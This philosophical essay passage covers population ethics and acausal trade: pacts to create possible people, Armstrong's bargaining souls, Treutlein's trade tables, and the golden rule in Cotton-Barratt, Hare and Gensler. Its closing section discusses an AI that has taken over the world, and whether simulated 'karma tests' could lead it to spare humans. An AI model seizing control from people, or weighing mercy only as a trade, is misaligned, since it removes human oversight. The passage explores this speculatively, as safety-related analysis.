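Many people are quite sure that a terrible life is worse than no life, but unsure whether a good life is better. McMahan describes the common belief that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but no moral reason to create someone just because her life would be worth living. *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* explores a similarly structured view about benefit, which it calls asymmetric comparativism. On this view, a bad life is worse for you than not existing, but a good life is incommensurable with not existing, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good for you.

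This would leave Bob with very little to offer. In his worlds you would go from having no life to having a good one, which wouldn't count as an improvement, even if he raised the value of that life from 7 to 70. In your own worlds you would still lose 3. The view therefore gives you no reason to create him, though doing so might not be a mistake, since incommensurable options can be hard to rank even when one of them includes a small loss.

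A pact to *avoid* creating people would do better. Suppose that you and Bob could each gain 2 by creating the other as a servant with a life worth −10, and that he will refrain only if you would. By refraining, you lose 2 in your own worlds, but in Bob's worlds you are spared a life that is 10 worse than none. The pact is worthwhile as long as 10q is greater than 2p, so your worlds could have almost five times the weight of his. You only have to think that a wretched life is worse than no life, not that a good one is better. McMahan's point about different lives also has less force here. You may not care about the friends you would make in Bob's world, but McMahan thinks that you would have an interest in avoiding suffering in any life.

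Broome's argument still applies, because if Tommy had never lived, there would have been no Tommy for it to be better for. But someone who accepts the argument can say Tommy's life is bad *for* him without saying it is worse for him than any alternative. Bykvist and Campbell think this kind of badness can explain why we shouldn't create people like him. It could also explain why you would want Bob to refrain.

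Being miserable also changes whether a person should comply with Prometheus. Suppose your life is worth −5, never existing is worth 0, and Prometheus is right about 90% of embryos. A policy of complying gives you a 90% chance of being born into that life, while a policy of refusing gives you a 10% chance. Refusing is therefore the better policy, even if complying requires no sacrifice. Prometheus would have to add a reward worth more than about 4.4 to make complying better. Someone who is certain that she already exists would comply for any reward, however small.

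## How far such trades would reach if they were sound

Suppose all five premises are true, so you use the machine to create Bob. The same argument applies to anyone else you can describe who would have created you on the same terms, such as Dora or Ed, and you can describe as many of these people as you have time to invent. If you should create Bob, it seems you should create all of them.

The third premise grants that Bob has enough weight to matter, and if he does, a great many others may too. The reader with the two plans, who worried about having to fill the universe with such people, therefore can't count on their long descriptions to give them too little weight. The only limit left is the burden on you of having them around, which grows with their number because people use up resources.

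Suppose there are 1,000 possible people, including you, and each is equally likely to exist first. Whoever does has 100 units of resources and a machine that can create the others. A life with s units is worth √s − 1, so a life needs more than one unit to be worth living. You belong to a group whose members would all create one another and share equally. You get to live if any member comes first, so a larger group makes you more likely to exist but leaves each member with less.

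| Size of the group | Value of each member's life | Average for each member over all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (you refuse everyone) | 9 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 81 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A selfish person does best in a group of 25, and would rather refuse everyone than join a group of more than 81. So she won't fill the universe, but she will accept a life worth 1 instead of 9. Her average is the group's total welfare divided by 1,000, so she chooses the same group size as someone maximizing total welfare. This brings her close to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. If people needed only a hundredth of a unit to have a life worth living, so that a life was worth √s − 0.1, the best group would have 2,500 members (if there were that many possible people) and each life would be worth 0.1.

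She also can't know which 24 people to choose. The 1,000 people can't consult one another, and if each picks a different 24, hardly any of the bargains will be mutual. The only group everyone would think of may be all 1,000, and in a group that large, every life would be worth less than nothing.

*For The People Who Are Still Alive* argues that there may be less reason to create lots of people in a very large world. If every possible person already lives somewhere, you and Bob don't need to create each other in order to exist. But this is a problem for a defender of the pact, because the pact only offers you something in worlds where you would otherwise not exist.

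### Souls who bargain before the universe begins

You could imagine one bargain that includes everybody, rather than choosing partners. Stuart Armstrong describes one in *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms*, on GreaterWrong. A disembodied soul represents each set of values an agent might have. These "waiting souls" meet before the universe begins, when nobody knows which agents will exist, and agree on how those agents will behave. Armstrong thinks this bargain comes too late for anyone who exists.

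The music-lover and the bollard-lover show why this leads everyone to pursue the same goal. Suppose they are equally likely to exist. At first, she could produce 1 more unit of bollards by giving up 1 unit of music, and he could produce 3 more units of music by giving up 1 unit of bollards. Their souls can agree that she will give up 2 units of music and he will give up 1 unit of bollards. Music gains 3 in his world and loses 2 in hers, while bollards gain 2 in her world and lose 1 in his, so the average amount of each rises. The souls can keep making such trades until both agents exchange music for bollards at the same rate. At that point, both are maximising the same weighted sum of music and bollards. Treutlein proves more generally that unless all the cooperators maximise the same weighted sum, someone could gain without anyone else losing.

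The souls still have to agree on the weights. Armstrong prefers to weight each soul by its probability of existing, so that an agent's influence fades gradually as the agent becomes less likely. Under equal weights, which he considers first, an agent with a one in a trillion chance of existing would count as much as one who is certain to exist, then count for nothing once its chance reached zero.

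An agent can lose in expectation whether the two goals are weighted equally or by each agent's probability of existing. Suppose the music-lover has an 80% chance of existing, the bollard-lover has the other 20%, and raising the other agent's goal by x units lowers one's own by x²/2. With equal weights, each would raise the other's goal by 1 unit and give up half a unit of their own, so the music-lover would lose 0.2 units in expectation. With probability weights, bollards count only a quarter as much as music. The music-lover would then raise bollards by a quarter of a unit, and the bollard-lover would raise music by 4 units and give up 8 units of bollards, for an expected loss of 1.4.

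| Weight of bollards (music = 1) | Average change in music | Average change in bollards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | −0.20 | +0.70 |
| 0.6 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| 0.25 (weights by probability) | +0.78 | −1.40 |

At equal weights, the music-lover's soul would do better to leave the meeting. If the weights are the probabilities, the bollard-lover's soul would do better to leave. A weight of 0.6 suits both, but they have to negotiate to find it. Armstrong allows for agents who join only if they gain compared with having no trade at all, and these agents won't maximise just any joint function that the others propose.

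If the souls agree, each agent who later exists has to do whatever best serves the joint function. If only two souls are at the meeting, the music-lover has to spend some of her time on bollards. But when every possible soul is present, her love of music is one term among countless others, and she can infer almost nothing about what to do from her own values. Some of the other terms will cancel hers, because some possible souls hate music, much as Anti-Bob cancelled out Bob.

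Armstrong also considers a narrower bargain, which counts an agent's values only if that agent exists at some point in the universe. Under this bargain, if the music-lover and the bollard-lover can't both exist, the music-lover has no reason to produce bollards. But this doesn't clearly exclude Bob, because you can decide whether he exists. If each person values only their own welfare, and Bob would have a life worth 7 but reduce your welfare by 3, creating him raises the total by 4. Armstrong's agents only decide how to use their resources, so his bargain doesn't have to deal with agents who can create new participants.

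### Partners who are unlikely or unusual

Armstrong's preferred rule gives little weight to a soul that is unlikely to be born. If it is born as an unusual agent, it can also expect little from distant partners. *Acausal trade: being unusual*, on GreaterWrong, considers a type of agent that might be fairly common or almost infinitely rare. If you are one of these agents, your existence is evidence that your type is common. Other agents don't have this evidence, so they still set very little aside for you. You can trade mainly with agents of your own type, who have little to offer if they want the same things as you.

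Unusual agents also have less reason to keep their side of the bargain. Armstrong imagines many humans with the same values, one of whom will decide what humanity does for distant agents. By chance it is you, and you make decisions in a completely different way from other humans. Distant agents base their expectations on ordinary humans, so they will treat humanity the same way even if you keep everything for yourself. If your values are unusual too, you have even less reason to cooperate, because you will hardly benefit from what those agents do for humanity. Humans couldn't exploit this by deliberately putting an eccentric in charge, since distant agents would then expect them to do so.

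Armstrong concludes that if every agent is unusual enough, there may be no acausal trade at all. This conclusion makes it less likely that you would have to fill the universe with Bobs. Almost anyone you can describe in detail is unusual, and the more detail you add, the less reason that person has to expect anything from you.

Treutlein calculates how much a trade shrinks when each partner doubts that the other exists. In his example, a large universe contains two types of agent with different goals. An agent's contribution to a goal is the square root of the fraction of her resources she spends on it. The table shows the effect of each type becoming less confident that any given distant agent is of the other type. The last column instead assumes logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources.

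| Probability that a distant agent is of the other type | Share of resources spent on the other goal | Gain from trade | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9% |

When the probability falls from a half to a tenth, the gain in the third column falls by much more than a factor of five. You expect to find fewer partners, and each partner gives you less because it has the same doubts about you. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". If returns are logarithmic, trade stays worthwhile at lower probabilities because the first few resources you spend on the other goal achieve so much.

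An agent who acts on her actual beliefs, as Treutlein's agents do, can't gain by trading with Bob. An updateless agent can. Her gains would shrink in much the same way as Bob's worlds lost weight in her prior, except that she can't create only part of Bob.

### The golden rule

Cotton-Barratt suggested that trades of this kind could account for some ordinary morality. If you trade with the person your neighbour would have been if your positions had been reversed, you end up following the golden rule, treating your neighbour as you would like your neighbour to treat you. Cotton-Barratt claimed only that the rule could have arisen this way, not that it did.

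The same idea could explain why people feel less obliged to strangers than to friends. Suppose you lose 10 by doing a favour that is worth 50 to the person who needs it, and you could equally well have been the one in need. Helping is a good trade if there is more than a one in five chance that the other person would have helped you, on condition that you would help them. You might put this chance at 90% for a close friend and 2% for someone in a distant country whose life you can hardly imagine, so you would help your friend and ignore the stranger. Cotton-Barratt thought that social changes could alter which role reversals come to mind, and so widen or narrow the circle of people we help. He thought this was something like a testable prediction, though he hadn't worked out the details. It would be hard to test, because sympathy would have much the same effect. People who see a famine on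 television may give more because they can now imagine being there, or because they feel sorry for the victims.

More speculatively, Cotton-Barratt suggested that people who traded with enough counterfactual partners would all come to act on something like an average of everyone's interests. No single person could shift this average more than a tiny amount, which might make it look like an objective morality. *acausal normalcy* argues that one-on-one trades matter less to our decisions than what it calls acausal normalcy.

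An average of everyone's interests sounds like what Rawls's parties might choose behind the "veil of ignorance", not knowing who they will turn out to be. *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018) claims that counterfactual mugging brings us close to the same choice. In its example, a poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich, and that he, the poor one, had resolved beforehand to give money away if God chose him.

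But a trader has to ask whether the poor man is telling the truth. If he would have kept everything, a rich person who is only trading owes him nothing, whereas someone choosing behind the veil would still want to protect him in case she turned out to be him. Cotton-Barratt recognised this difference. In his version, you count other people's interests only to the extent that they trade too, so you do less for those who can't or won't, such as babies and animals, and more for the powerful, because they can do more for you. He added that this needn't leave the helpless worse off, because if you already cared about them, your trading partners now have a reason to help them on your behalf.

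### Being glad to have been born

The golden rule can also be used to argue for creating people, without any promise that they would have created you. In *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, R. M. Hare (1975) extended the rule from what we want others to do for us to what we are glad they did. He argued that if you are glad nobody ended the pregnancy that led to your birth, you have a reason not to end a pregnancy that would lead to a life like yours. Hare saw that this reasoning also applies to conceiving children. He thought other considerations could outweigh the reason, for example if having this child would prevent the birth of another who would have a better life.

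Hare's argument reaches further than Bob's pact in one way, because it applies to people who would never have done anything for you. Your parents did you the favour, and you pass it on to somebody else. Hare's argument is also less strange, since you don't need to know what anybody would have done in a world without you.

You could reply that being glad of something doesn't commit you to doing it for others. If your grandparents met because a drunken sailor missed his ship, you can be glad that he was drunk without thinking that sailors ought to drink. You can also be glad that a stranger once gave you a winning lottery ticket without having to buy tickets for strangers. Hare needs a further reason why we should pass on this particular benefit. As a utilitarian he has one, but then the appeal to gladness adds little to his argument.

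Harry Gensler's similar argument avoids part of this problem because it depends on what you would consent to. Peped's *1.2 Sanctity Of Life* explains his principle that if you think it would be all right to do something to another person, consistency requires you to consent to the idea of someone doing it to you in similar circumstances. Someone who wouldn't mind never having been born can consent to the idea that her parents might have stayed childless, so this test gives her no reason to have children. In the terms of the pact, she assigns a high value, N, to her own absence. Wilson's *On a Kantian Argument Against Abortion* rejects both Gensler's general principle and its application to abortion.

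### Mercy from a powerful AI

Some people hope that an AI that had taken over the world would spare humans because they would have spared it if they had won. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, an essay from April 2025, suggests how the AI could gain by doing so. Humans who had kept control could simulate worlds in which an agent wrongly believes that it is all-powerful, and edit its thoughts so that even mathematics seems to confirm this. If the agent treated weaker agents kindly, the humans would give it resources in the real world. An AI that had really won couldn't quite rule out being in such a test, so it might use 0.0000001% of the universe to be kind, or about ten trillion stars by the essay's count of those within reach. Unlike the monkeys in Soares's parable, these humans would be offering a reward that depended on what the AI did. But the reward would matter to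 the AI only if the AI might be in the simulation or gave weight to worlds that logic rules out.

One critic answered that a few humans running such tests to fool an AI would give it little evidence that tests were common. The essay's author replied that a remote possibility would be enough. Another critic, who had proposed deals between nearby branches of the quantum multiverse, asked how the AI would know whom to be kind to. The simulators might care about octopuses or rocks, or want it to create new agents instead of sparing existing ones. The author thought there was room to be kind to every weaker agent, but the critic replied that there wouldn't be if you relaxed what counts as an "agent" and as "existing". At a billionth of the universe each, a billion kinds of beneficiary would use up all of it. The author then suggested rewarding the AI directly for sparing humans, and changing only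 how likely an AI seemed to win. The critic said this could work, but wasn't sure we could still talk about humans in a world with different logic.
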